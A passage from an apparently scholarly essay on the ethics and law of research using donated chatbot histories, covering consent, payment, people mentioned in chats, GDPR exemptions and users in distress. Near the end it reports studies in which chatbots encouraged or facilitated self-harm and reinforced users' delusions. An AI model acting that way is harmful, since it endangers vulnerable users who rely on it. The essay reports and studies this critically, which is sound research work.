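Chat histories are also far too long for donors to check. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 300 people. The average history had 461 conversations, with about 2,750 exchanges in total. A donor who spent 30 seconds on each exchange would need about 23 hours to check a history of that length.

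These donors' ChatGPT histories spanned 714 days on average. Karnam and colleagues compared them with 300 of the most active WildChat users, whose histories averaged 333 days. The donors had written most of their chats before they heard of the study. Long histories let researchers follow how one person's use changes, but they also make donors easier to identify.

GPT-4o labelled 35% of the conversations as containing personal data. The figure was above 50% for job searches and for drafting emails, so a donor who removed only the chats about health would still share a lot of personal data. Information about family and friends, who had not agreed to donate anything, was among the most common kinds.

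### Four collections of donated chats

Karnam and colleagues recruited donors in the United States and four European countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, used Clickworker, a site that pays for small online tasks. Their paper is unrelated to OpenAI's study of the same name. Ammari and colleagues put up flyers on an American campus. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* used the paid American panel of Measure Protocol, a data company.

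| | US and Europe | India, Nigeria, Brazil, Pakistan | US campus | US commercial panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 300 | 1,252 | 36 | 2,626 |
| Material | 138,000 conversations | 202,590 conversations | 1,631 conversations | Over 1.1 million prompts |
| Payment | $5 for conversations, up to $7 more for a survey and other files | A fixed sum, at or above the local minimum wage for the expected time | $10, plus $2 for each friend recruited, up to $20 | Through the panel |
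| Removing identifiers | Team did not collect the profile file | Script in the donor's browser | After upload, before researchers looked | Before researchers received the chats |
| Access to the text | Research team | Research team, and approved academics for part of it | Research team, with a release planned | Authorised team members |
| Deletion | Within three years of the project's end | Donors can withdraw | Not possible on request after upload | Researchers do not know who the donors are |

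Karnam and colleagues write that people donated "through their GDPR data rights", but 149 of the 300 lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally gives users no right of access against OpenAI. Some American states have similar laws, but in practice these donors depended on OpenAI offering its export tool to everyone. The GDPR applies to a European university that holds Americans' chats, so these donors may have rights against the researchers that they lack against OpenAI.

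The table's row on access covers only people, but AI companies also processed the text in both of the large university studies. Karnam and colleagues sent the chats to GPT-4o through an educational account that OpenAI does not train on, and reasoned that OpenAI already had them. This is mostly convincing, although a donor may have deleted a chat from ChatGPT after exporting it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also sent the opening exchanges of each conversation to a Google model that turns text into embeddings, so a second AI company processed chats that people had typed into ChatGPT. The terms of service rule out training on these chats, but the recruitment notice, as the paper summarises it, did not mention outside companies.

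Roy Chowdhury and Garimella considered releasing their data publicly, as Ai2 did with WildChat, but decided against it because their donors had agreed to research, not publication, and because several years of conversations can identify someone even without names. The team published labels for each conversation, such as its topic and month, and the donor's age, gender and country. Academics can apply for part of the text under an agreement that bans re-identification, redistribution and commercial use.

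In the campus study's consent form, the team told students that they could withdraw at any time, but also that it could not delete a donated history on request because it kept no record of whose it was. Keeping no such record protects students if the data leak, but it leaves them little to withdraw after they upload their histories. The team could have avoided this problem by giving each student a random code, storing the code with the history but not with the student's name, and deleting any history whose code a student sent in.

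The form also stated that de-identified data might be shared "in aggregated form", so students who read it could reasonably have expected only totals to be shared. Ammari and colleagues now plan to release the de-identified dataset itself, after further checks for identifying content.

### What donors understand

In *Meaningful informed consent?*, Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to think aloud as they donated data from services such as YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn. Participants saw charts of their data and could search the data and delete parts before donating. They enjoyed learning about their media habits, but most misunderstood or overlooked the option to search and delete. They also saw the charts as objective, even when the data were incomplete or contradicted their own sense of how they used a platform. They considered privacy when choosing which platforms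 to donate from, but much less during the donation itself.

Twenty people are too few to show how common these mistakes are, and none of them donated chats. Still, the study shows that an unedited file is poor evidence that the donor was happy to share all of it. It also suggests that researchers should offer privacy choices early. People donating data from several platforms can leave out Facebook, but people asked only for their ChatGPT histories have no such choice. Researchers could instead start by asking them which months or topics to exclude.

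The consent may still be valid. Under Bromwich and Millum's undemanding standard, people have to understand what they are agreeing to, and a donor who never finds the delete button can still understand that researchers will read their chats. But the button's presence alone doesn't show that consent was well informed.

Agreement is very weak evidence of understanding. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised experiment, quizzed people on a privacy policy before asking them to accept it. When people could accept regardless of their score, 96.9% of those who had understood enough agreed, as did 97.3% of those who had not. Donors may well think harder, because donating two years of chats is less routine than accepting a policy. Some versions of the experiment allowed only people who passed the quiz to agree, and a chat study could do the same. Three questions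 would probably be enough: who will read the chats, whether the donor can get them deleted, and whether an AI company will process them.

Showing people their data is supposed to help them decide whether to donate it, but it can also influence the decision. In *Me Among Us*, Chen and Pino (2026) asked 24 graduate students at their own institution to donate their calendars without payment. Seven of the eight students who saw charts comparing them with their peers donated, compared with three of the eight who saw charts of only the student body as a whole. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). All 15 donors felt that they knew enough to decide, though Groot Kormelink's participants show that people can feel informed and still miss something important.

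One response is to treat consent as an ongoing process. In *Beyond Data Transactions* (2023), Gómez Ortega and colleagues studied 22 people who had donated recordings of what they said to Google's voice assistant. They concluded that people can become adequately informed if they explore their data gradually, and proposed that researchers support this before, during and after the donation. This seems to suit voice commands, which are short. For chats, researchers would also have to tell people what analysing a long history as a whole can reveal. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), for example, told its donors at recruitment that the research was about what AI systems can infer about them.

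### Who donates and what they leave out

Most people asked to donate their data seem to refuse or give up. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* reports that researchers asked 2,318 German users for their social media data in 2024, offering €5 for the first platform and €3 for each additional one. Of these users, 297 (12.8%) donated.

Of those donors, 40 deleted something before donating. They mostly removed text they had written, such as comments and searches, and the names of people they followed. No one deleted any of their TikTok watch history. Donors who deleted items were younger than the others (31 on average, compared with 38), and they often removed most of a category. Facebook donors who deleted anything in the first round removed about 80% of the affected records.

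A chat history consists largely of the kind of text these donors deleted. If chat donors delete as freely, they may remove the conversations about illness or relationships that a study is about, and the study would then underestimate how common these conversations are. Not letting donors delete anything would be worse, since people would then have to share everything or nothing. Researchers could report how many conversations each donor removed without recording their content.

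People who donate also differ from people who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Character.AI users a browser extension that exported their chats and let them redact passages on their own computers. Users were more likely to donate if they were single, had used the service for longer or disclosed more to it, and less likely if they used it more intensively or reported higher wellbeing. The researchers corrected for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's probability of donating and uses it to adjust the results. Nobody can fully check this correction, and the same is true of the adjustments that Ploug suggests for health records.

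Stigma deters some people from donating their conversations. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people take subjective personal questions to ChatGPT and Claude, notes that embarrassment about using AI makes them reluctant to share. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) collected 48,495 conversations from 82 American adults and found that people could still hesitate for fear of judgement, even though the team removed identifying details and arranged for the AI service to retain nothing. By contrast, people harmed by a chatbot may be especially keen to donate.

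Researchers' entry rules narrow the sample further. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and *LLMs as Oracles* required more than 50 conversations and regular personal use. These rules suit studies of habitual users, but the resulting samples can't show how common personal use is among all account holders.

Donation rates can look higher when people who drop out are not counted. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 91.7% of 205 people in Switzerland donated data for a public-interest AI project, and the rate barely differed between versions of the request. But the analysis excluded 79 of the 291 people who began the survey because they did not finish it. Counting all 79 as refusals would lower the rate to about 66%.

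Researchers reply that they are not trying to measure whole populations. Karnam and colleagues present their results as signs of broader trends. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn against treating their figures as national estimates, because their donors are digitally literate people who do paid tasks online, and two thirds are men. They add that comparisons within one person's history do not depend on the sample being typical. For example, they found that the share of conversations in which people expressed something personal rose by 13.7 percentage points between donors' first three active months and their last three. Comparing donors with their earlier selves is a good answer to the complaint that different people joined at different times, but it doesn't show that people who refused to donate changed in the same way.

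### Payment in richer and poorer countries

Paying users for their data can be an undue inducement, an offer attractive enough to make people accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. American research rules require consent procedures to minimise undue influence. The EDPB's 2020 general guidelines on consent allow incentives, but the controller must show that people chose freely.

How researchers calculate payment affects the pressure on people to share their data. Karnam and colleagues paid by the file, so a donor who withheld their uploaded documents and images gave up $3. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid for the time the task was likely to take, which gives people less reason to add something they would rather keep private. But they paid only for completed uploads, so anyone who requested the export and then decided not to donate presumably earned nothing. Ammari and colleagues paid $2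 for each recruited friend, which creates a different pressure because it can be awkward to refuse a friend who will be paid if you agree.

Researchers can offer donors in poorer countries too much or too little. Five dollars would tempt many people in Lagos more than people in Berlin. Tying pay to local wages makes the temptation more equal, but researchers then pay less for an equally private history, even though donating is no less risky where wages are lower. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that religious questions were a distinctive use of ChatGPT in Pakistan, where the law allows the death penalty for blasphemy. They also note that data protection is weakest in the markets where people most need it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* paid Clickworker's standard rates and asked its Indian donors for their caste, but left caste out of the analysis because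 predicting it is so sensitive in India.

The case for paying is still fairly strong. Without payment, researchers would be taking something valuable from people with little money, and mostly people with time to spare would take part. Earlier chat donation studies covered only Europe and the United States, so avoiding poorer countries would leave their users out of the research. There is also some evidence that payment does not make people overlook risk. When Halpern and colleagues (2004) described hypothetical drug trials to patients with high blood pressure, larger payments made the patients more willing to join but no less sensitive to the risks. These patients were American and had no real money at stake, so the finding may not apply to someone who relies on online tasks for income.

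Paying donors a decent local rate for their time seems acceptable, provided that they keep the money if they delete conversations or withdraw later. Otherwise they would have to give up the payment to protect their privacy.

### Reliance on providers' exports

Researchers can collect only what an export contains, and companies decide most of that. Veys, Serrano and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 42 people about six companies' data downloads, which varied in format, organisation and completeness. The German social media study lost an unknown number of donations because Facebook changed the structure of its files during the second round and the team's script could no longer read the files.

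Dependence on company exports also shapes which chatbots researchers study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose ChatGPT because its export gives users a complete, dated history, so their findings leave out people who mainly use Gemini or the assistant in WhatsApp. Zhang and colleagues had to build their own extension for Character.AI. Researchers can write separate instructions for each service and update them often, as the CANDOR team does, but they can't recover records that a company leaves out of its export.

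At least in Europe, people's legal right to access their data protects researchers if a company switches off its export feature. The Commission's first draft of the Digital Omnibus could weaken that protection by letting companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might argue that donating chats to a university is such a purpose. The EU could prevent this by stating in the final law that research is a legitimate reason to ask for one's data.

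### Paid panels and the word "donation"

Chen and Pino define data donation as handing over personal data "without expecting immediate return". Their own participants fit this definition, but people who receive $5 for their conversations do not. *The effect of digital nudges on the willingness to donate data*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, defines it only as sharing data voluntarily, with informed consent and for a purpose in the public interest, so a paid donor can qualify. Fang and colleagues' project falls in between, since donors get a personal report on their year with AI. MIT Media Lab advertises it as "playful and reflective".

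The word "donation" has some merit, because it distinguishes chats that people chose to hand over from scraped chats. But it can mislead both readers and donors. Donors who see the transaction as a gift may feel awkward about asking for better pay or for their data back. Unlike blood donors, they also keep what they donate, and so does the provider. Where researchers pay, "paid data sharing" would be more accurate.

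The term "donation" fits commercial panels least well. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, researchers at Stripe Partners, a British consultancy, selected about 84,000 conversations on health and finance from Measure Protocol's paid panel. Two team members labelled 4,000 excerpts by hand to train the software that sorted the conversations. The panel members had agreed to share their chats for research, but this study was a secondary use of the chats.

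Panels have the advantages of supplying thousands of histories quickly and keeping donors anonymous to the researchers. But this anonymity also prevents researchers from answering donors' questions or finding out what they understood. If the panel's form asked only for consent to "research", the EDPB would probably consider it too vague to count as broad consent. The UK GDPR has similar rules and applies to controllers in Britain even when the donors are American. Before buying, a research team should therefore ask to see the exact wording that panel members accepted. It should also require the company to pass on withdrawals, because panel members who change their minds can't know which researchers have their chats.

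## People mentioned in the conversation

A woman might give a chatbot her sister's messages about depression, a nurse might describe a patient's symptoms, and a man's former partner might ask how to divide the furniture. Unlike panel members who regret sharing their chats, the sister, the patient and the man do not know that anything about them was shared. The user cannot consent for them, and researchers usually have no way to reach them.

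### Interdependent privacy

Privacy researchers use the term "interdependent privacy" for cases where one person's privacy depends on what other people choose to share. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) explain in *IDP-Bench* that some records concern several people from the start, like a group photo or a shared calendar. Others, like a genetic test, describe one person but support conclusions about people connected to them, such as the patient's children. A chat into which a user has pasted other people's messages is the first kind of record.

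The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Better consent forms for the quiz-takers would not have helped, because most of the data was about other people.

Economists would call this a negative externality, a harm that a decision causes to someone who had no part in it. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) applies the term to doorbell cameras that film the neighbours. It examines the privacy policies of 20 video doorbells and cameras and finds that manufacturers who mention bystanders mostly do so in disclaimers that make the device's owner responsible. Chatbot providers do much the same when they make users promise that they have every permission needed for what they paste.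 Paid donation adds a further imbalance, because the donor gets five dollars while the sister bears part of the risk and gets nothing.

One WildChat user, a journalist, pasted in WhatsApp messages containing information about other people and asked for help drafting an article. The journalist had agreed to the conversation's publication in order to use the chatbot, but the people in the messages had not agreed to it. Some of them may have been sources who expected the journalist to protect them.

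In contrast, Akito Hattori, the independent researcher behind *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG*, did not publish the raw messages. The study used 358,896 messages from a personal LINE account, but the paper prints only totals and invented examples, so readers learn nothing about Hattori's correspondents, who had not consented. During the research, however, Google's NotebookLM received every message, and OpenAI's models received excerpts to summarise and index.

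Most people seem to want a say when someone else shares their data with researchers. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) includes a survey of 334 American WhatsApp users, 96.1% of whom agreed that researchers working with one member of a chat should first get the other members' consent. Most still wanted this even if nobody could link the data to a member. Only 41.0% trusted their contacts to share data appropriately, and 37.2% did not. One respondent would stop writing to anyone who shared their data.

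It is easy to agree with such a statement in a survey, and the respondents did not have to weigh consent against any particular research. They were also thinking about WhatsApp groups, where the other members are easy to find. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people think a friend is free to give away whatever they send them.

### How many chats describe other people

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of chats that contain details about other living people. Mireshghallah and colleagues counted identifying information in WildChat but did not separate users' information from that of the people they wrote about. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* reports personal information in 428,865 donated messages (34.5%), but the audit looked for what users disclosed about themselves. Karnam and colleagues come closer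 because they list relationships among the kinds of personal data their donors disclosed. Such disclosures were less common than some other kinds but not negligible, though a remark about a relationship may reveal little about the other person.

The examples in these studies suggest that the share is substantial. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that users who wanted help with a reply often pasted private emails and text messages word for word. One user asked for a recommendation letter and included a student's marks. Another complained about a girlfriend's video. Fiction is harder to classify because a user who asks for an erotic story may name the characters after real acquaintances, which neither a reader nor a program can easily detect.

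A provider could fairly cheaply use a model to measure the share of chats that describe a living person other than the user. A university could have people code a random sample by hand. If 20% of 1,000 sampled chats described somebody else, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Deciding what counts would be harder, since "my boss is annoying" and three pages about a sister's illness both describe another person.

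### The household exemption and exported chats

If the two sisters live in Germany, the GDPR applies, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". This exemption almost certainly covers a woman who asks a chatbot how to comfort her sister, so her sister has no claim against her under the GDPR. It does not cover the provider, because under the regulation's preamble the law still applies to companies that supply the means for household activities. It would not cover the nurse or the journalist either, since both were working.

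The exemption is also narrower than many people would expect. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had made a web page about her parish colleagues, which mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The EU Court of Justice held that the foot injury was health data and that publishing it to an unlimited audience was not a household activity. A user who agrees to put a chat about a relative into an open dataset could be in a similar position, probably without realising it.

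The household exemption does not cover a university that studies the chat, even if the conversation was domestic, and it would not cover an independent researcher either. If Hattori had lived in Europe, searching the LINE archive for an old address would have been a household activity, but writing a paper about the archive probably would not have been.

If the woman wants to donate the chat, she can use her rights to get a copy of her data and to move it elsewhere. Under Articles 15(4) and 20(4), these rights must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". Returning the sister's messages to the woman does little harm because she already has them, but passing them to a university exposes them to new readers.

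European data protection authorities dealt with a similar problem in their 2017 guidelines on data portability. When someone moves their emails to a new service, the new provider may hold the correspondents' data as long as the user stays in control of it and uses it for personal purposes. The provider may not use the data for its own purposes. A university that analyses a donated chat has its own purposes, so the donor's right to move the file does not by itself allow the university to study the sister. The university needs a separate legal basis and, because the messages concern depression, an exception under Article 9.

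The woman's explicit consent does not extend to her sister's health data. A post by the woman about her sister's depression would not help either, because the EDPB does not treat a friend's or relative's post as data the person concerned has manifestly made public. Even if the sister had mentioned her diagnosis on Instagram, that would not make the rest of her health information public. The university would therefore probably have to rely on a national research law, such as Germany's.

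### The duty to tell the sister

Article 14 of the GDPR requires a controller that obtains personal data from someone other than the person concerned to inform that person, normally within a month. The controller must explain who it is, why it wants the data and where the data came from. A full notice would inform the sister of her rights, but she would also learn from it that the university got her messages from the woman's chatbot account. Revealing that the woman had confided in a chatbot could easily do more damage to the family than the research would.

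There are exceptions, but the EDPB wants controllers to interpret them strictly and not rely on them routinely. One covers people whom a controller cannot find despite reasonable efforts, and it fits a file of chats without names. Under Article 11, a controller also need not collect extra information to identify people merely to comply with the GDPR, so the university does not have to find out who the sister is in order to notify her.

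The university would find it harder to claim that notice is impossible when the chat was donated, because it can ask the woman to pass on a message. It could argue instead that the effort would be disproportionate. If 300 donors had each mentioned 20 people, the university would need 6,000 notices, and many would depend on a donor who had a reason not to deliver them. The EDPB expects the university to weigh that effort against the effect on people who are never told, taking into account the university's safeguards. A study that only counts topics would pass this test easily, but one that quotes people's messages might not.

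The university might also claim that notifying the people mentioned would seriously impair the study, since some donors would refuse to take part if they had to tell an estranged husband. But a controller may withhold notice on this ground only where strictly necessary, and awkwardness seems too weak a reason.

The university should still publish a web page explaining that the chats may describe users' relatives. The relatives will almost never see it, but it lets regulators and journalists see what the university is doing, which gives some protection to people who cannot look after their own interests.

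### Family histories, letters and memoirs

Medicine has faced this problem for a long time. Doctors routinely ask patients which relatives had cancer or depression without asking the relatives first. In the late 1990s, Virginia Commonwealth University sent an adult twin a questionnaire about her family's health. Her father read it and found questions about whether he had had depression or abnormal genitals. He complained to federal regulators that the university was studying him without his consent.

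The regulators faulted the university's ethics committee for failing to consider whether relatives were human subjects, and in early 2000 they temporarily halted research on people there. Two years later, a federal advisory committee concluded that people do not become human subjects merely because a participant mentions them. It left ethics committees to judge individual cases based on factors such as how much information the researchers collect and how sensitive it is.

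That rule is sensible for chats too, but harder to apply. The Virginia team could have deleted a question about the father, but researchers who receive chat histories didn't write the questions and may not know whom the chats describe until they have read them.

Iceland's Supreme Court went further in 2003, when a woman objected to the transfer of her dead father's medical records to a national health database. The court accepted that she had an interest of her own, because the records could reveal traits she had inherited. It also found that encrypting people's identities did not protect them enough, since other details in the records could identify them.

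The EDPB asks for particular caution with genetic data because of the risk to participants' relatives. A chat is in some ways worse for a relative than a genetic test. The test usually gives only a probability that a participant's sister carries a gene, whereas in a chat the participant can state outright that the sister is depressed. That statement can be wrong or spiteful, and she has no chance to correct it. However, a chat about a period of depression becomes less revealing over the years, unlike evidence of a mutation that runs in the family.

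Memoir writers have argued that people may tell their own stories even when others appear in them. In *The Camera My Mother Gave Me*, Susanna Kaysen described her relationship with a boyfriend without naming him, and changed some details about him. His friends recognised him anyway, and he sued. In 2004 a Massachusetts court dismissed the case, largely because Kaysen had a right to write about her own experience and the details about him were closely connected to it.

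Niema Ash wrote a book about her friendship with the singer Loreena McKennitt, including McKennitt's health and her grief for her fiancé. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), Ash argued that these were her own experiences as well. The English Court of Appeal upheld an order against publishing much of this material, because McKennitt had confided it to Ash as a friend.

The sister confided in the woman in much the same way. But Kaysen and Ash were telling their own stories, and each chose what to include and took responsibility for it under her own name. A researcher who copies a chat into a dataset isn't telling their own story, so the best argument for the memoirist doesn't apply to the researcher. Archives of private letters are a closer comparison. They often keep letters about living people closed for decades, even when the family that donated the letters would let anyone read them.

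### Consent, anonymity or risk

One position is that researchers need the consent of everyone a chat describes. In the sisters' case, the woman could simply ask her sister, choosing a good moment to explain what she did. The Weizenbaum Institute describes how Katharina Knop-Hülß did something similar with the group chats of choirs, sports clubs and volunteers, whose members saw pseudonymised logs before deciding whether to take part.

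A general rule requiring consent from everyone mentioned in a conversation would give a veto to people who should not have one. A woman who asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband may want researchers to learn from her conversation, but to get the husband's consent, they would have to tell him about her plans. Studies of bullying bosses and negligent landlords would have the same problem, and the conversations left to study would mostly be those in which everyone behaved well.

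Others think removing identifiers is enough. In *WhatsApp Explorer*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) accept that the "gateway user" who donates a group chat cannot consent for its other members. They conclude that researchers should either obtain the members' consent or credibly anonymise their data. Their tool replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses during upload, and excludes small groups and conversations between two people.

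That tool is designed to exclude messages like those between the sisters, but once the woman has pasted them into a chatbot, they arrive with the rest of her chat history.

Removing both sisters' names may also do very little to hide who they are. If the chat still mentions that the woman teaches at the primary school in a small coastal town and sings in its choir, a colleague who reads it could recognise her. If the colleague knows that she has only one sister, the words "my sister" identify that sister as clearly as her name would. If she had three sisters, the colleague would have a one in three chance of guessing correctly, and a passing remark about a job or a baby would probably show which sister she meant. The sister can therefore be as easy to identify as the woman, even if the university deletes all of the sister's own details.

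Asking for consent to donate a chat can make the people mentioned in it easier to identify. If the woman signs a consent form, the university may have her name, and from that it can easily work out who her sister is. This would be much harder if it had received the same chat without names. The university should still use a consent form, but store it where nobody who reads the chats can match the two.

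A third view is that only the risk to the people mentioned matters. This view deals well with the case of the violent husband, and explains why adding the sister's chat to a total seems harmless. It works less well when researchers have to estimate the risk for someone they know only from another person's complaints. They can't tell whether the sister is fighting for custody of her children or applying for a job with a security check. And if she would hate the idea of strangers reading her messages, a low risk of exposure doesn't address her objection.

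Which of these positions is right seems to depend on how the chat is used. Risk is a reasonable test when software counts topics, or when a small team reads chats in confidence with good safeguards. The sister's claim is much stronger when someone wants to quote her messages or publish the whole conversation, because the words are hers and publication can't be undone. In those cases, researchers should get her consent or leave her words out.

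### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it does for the sister | What it costs the research |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting pasted messages | Removes her own words | Chats about relationships become hard to follow |
| Paraphrasing examples | Stops readers from searching for her sentences | Nobody can study or check the exact wording |
| Restricting access | Reduces the chance that an acquaintance reads the chat | Fewer outsiders can test the results |
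| Accepting objections | Lets her have passages removed, if she finds out | Staff time, and copies that no longer match |

Deleting pasted messages requires software that can identify whose information they contain. Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models on 97 invented situations, such as a request to share a group photo. Six models recognised that the information belonged to several people over 90% of the time. But seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate.

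The high scores for recognising shared information are weaker evidence than they seem, because the right answer was always that several people had a stake. A model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. Sharing was also inappropriate in every case, so the test cannot show how often a model would delete harmless text. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But if 10,000 chats each contained one pasted message, a filter that caught 90% of those messages would still miss 1,000.

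Even a perfect filter for messages from other people would affect some studies more than others. People paste these messages when they want advice about a relationship, so a study of loneliness would lose many of its most informative conversations, while a study of programming would lose few. Researchers can at least mark each deletion with a neutral description, such as "message from a relative about their health", and report how many conversations they cut.

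Researchers who study messaging can sometimes work without the text of the messages. Dona, a tool for donating message histories, removes the text and the senders' names before any data leaves the donor's device, according to Bielefeld University's *Data Protection Notice*. The Psychonomic Society's *Donate your messaging data without donating your secrets* reports that the remaining data still shows how evenly two people contribute to a conversation. Most questions about chatbots require the text, but a study of when and how long people chat could use the same method.

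Donors can help too. Hussain and colleagues cite an experiment by Franz and Benlian (2022), in which people disclosed less about others once they were more aware of the consequences. A donation website could ask donors to exclude chats that contain other people's messages, or to ask the senders first. Some donors would quit, but those who continued would have to think about the people they were exposing.

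Paraphrasing takes little effort, and most studies could do it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who collected chat histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, removed exact ages, amounts, drug names and places from their examples. They also avoided combining an occupation with a medical condition, and chose no example that depended on a rare combination of details. These steps make donors harder to recognise, which also protects their relatives. However, the examples look more ordinary than the data, and the unusual cases may be the ones readers most need to know about.

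Restricted access works best when it accounts for who might recognise whom. A student assistant from the woman's town might identify her from her choir at once, which a stranger in another country is unlikely to do. Ammari and colleagues recruited all their donors from a single campus, where someone reading the conversations could plausibly know a donor's roommate. Teams in that position could have people at another university read the conversations, although those readers would understand less of the local context.

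Letting people object is the weakest safeguard, because they must first know about the data. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a dataset built from discussions on Wikipedia, provides an address for removal requests, and Wikipedia's editors can look for their own public comments. The sister has nothing to look for, and if she wrote to Ammari and colleagues, they would have no record of which history came from whom.

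An unconditional right to object, which the EDPB lists among the safeguards a project can offer, would spare the sister from having to explain her situation, but it would also let the violent husband demand the removal of his wife's account of him. A project could limit the removal by deleting only the passages that identify the objector. Staff should also be careful how they answer him. Unless the law requires more, they could promise to remove anything that matches his request, and give the same reply whether or not they find anything.

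## Transcripts from children and people in distress

The sister cannot agree to research on her messages because she does not know about it. Some users who know about a study may still be unable to give valid consent because they are too young or too unwell. Researchers who interview volunteers can often notice this when they meet, but those who study stored chats may learn a user's age or state of mind only by reading the text after collecting it.

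The user's condition can also change between the chat and the request for consent. WildChat asked visitors for permission just before they typed, so some may have clicked "OK" during a crisis. People who donate old chats decide later, when they may have recovered or become ill again.

Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, ran into this problem before chatbots were common. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had set up to sell customer service software. Texters had accepted terms that allowed this, but many people were appalled that a crisis line would treat those terms as consent, and the charity ended the arrangement within days. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* still allows it to share anonymised data with researchers. People can also request deletion by texting "DELETE",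 which makes it easy to reconsider after a crisis.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

The most detailed research on chats from people in distress comes from a group based mainly at Stanford University. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. All 19 logs showed signs of delusions, beliefs that persist despite evidence against them. Some users thought they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and many thought the chatbot was conscious.

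Between September 2025 and January 2026, volunteers could upload their chat logs to the team through an online survey in which every question was optional. The rest of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With those people's consent, the Project had identifiers removed before the researchers saw the chats, and it did not pass on their ages or other background details.

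An ethics committee approved the study. Moore and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they de-identified every log before analysis, will not release the logs in full, and trained everyone on the project in research with human subjects.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These results show why researchers should study such chats. A survey could not have measured these rates, because few people remember exactly what a chatbot replied during a crisis.

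### Capacity and dependence

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, an adult lacks it if an impairment of the mind stops them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice. A diagnosis alone does not show that someone lacks capacity. The EDPB likewise says in its draft guidelines that patients can consent freely unless their condition severely affects them, in which case controllers should not rely on their consent.

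Someone with delusions can understand every line of a consent form and still donate their chats for a delusional reason. Two of the 19 users felt they had to share their supposed discoveries with authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. To someone in that state, a university's request for their chats could look like proof that the discovery was real. Volunteers who describe their experience as harmful have probably begun to question such beliefs, but researchers recruiting ordinary chatbot users could not assume this about their participants.

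Dependence can also make it hard to refuse. The EDPB says that participants such as prisoners, pupils and unemployed people may have too little power to consent freely, and advises controllers to choose another legal basis if they have any doubt. People attached to a chatbot could be in a similar position. Moore and colleagues found that users often feared losing "their" chatbot, so a request from the company that runs it could feel like a threat. A request from the chatbot itself would be worse. Members of a support group may feel a milder pressure to please the people who helped them.

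Researchers who use a legal basis other than consent do not necessarily have to exclude anyone. A university may be able to rely on public interest and a national research law, while still seeking research consent from everyone able to give it. Some countries also let a spouse, relative or guardian consent for a patient who cannot. But in an EDPB example, a private institute studying people with a neurological disease has no such law. It asks a patients' organisation for advice, then excludes people too ill to consent.

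The objection to this solution is that it leaves out the people the research most needs to understand. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from 185 accounts that people submitted through the Human Line Project's website. Of those who wrote about somebody else, 60% described a loss of insight, meaning that the person affected did not recognise their beliefs as a sign of illness, compared with 22% of those who wrote about themselves. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people without insight are less likely to report their own delusions, though relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases. Either way, a study limited to people who come forward themselves would miss many of the most serious episodes.

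Many evaluations of chatbots avoid the problem by having one AI play the user. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, points out that this assumes an AI can imitate real users accurately. An AI playing someone in a delusional state would need to be especially convincing.

The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, tells researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them. For chats, that balance depends on how researchers will use them. Publishing the words of someone who could not consent seems wrong, but counting that person's chat in a total exposes them very little and may be the only way to learn how often such conversations happen.

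### Later uses of the logs

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which models how users and chatbots reinforce each other's delusional statements, almost certainly reused the 19 people's chats. It does not say so explicitly, but it also had 19 participants, similar recruitment routes and only 1,115 fewer messages, and it refers readers to the earlier paper for its method of reading the conversations.

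*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot test built from the logs and identifies the 391,562-message collection as its source. The researchers gave current models real excerpts of up to 20 messages and scored the replies. Morrin and colleagues analysed a different dataset of 185 accounts, which contains survey answers and no chats, although some of the same people may appear in both.

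| | Moore and colleagues, March | Mehta and colleagues, April | Moore and colleagues, August | Morrin and colleagues, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
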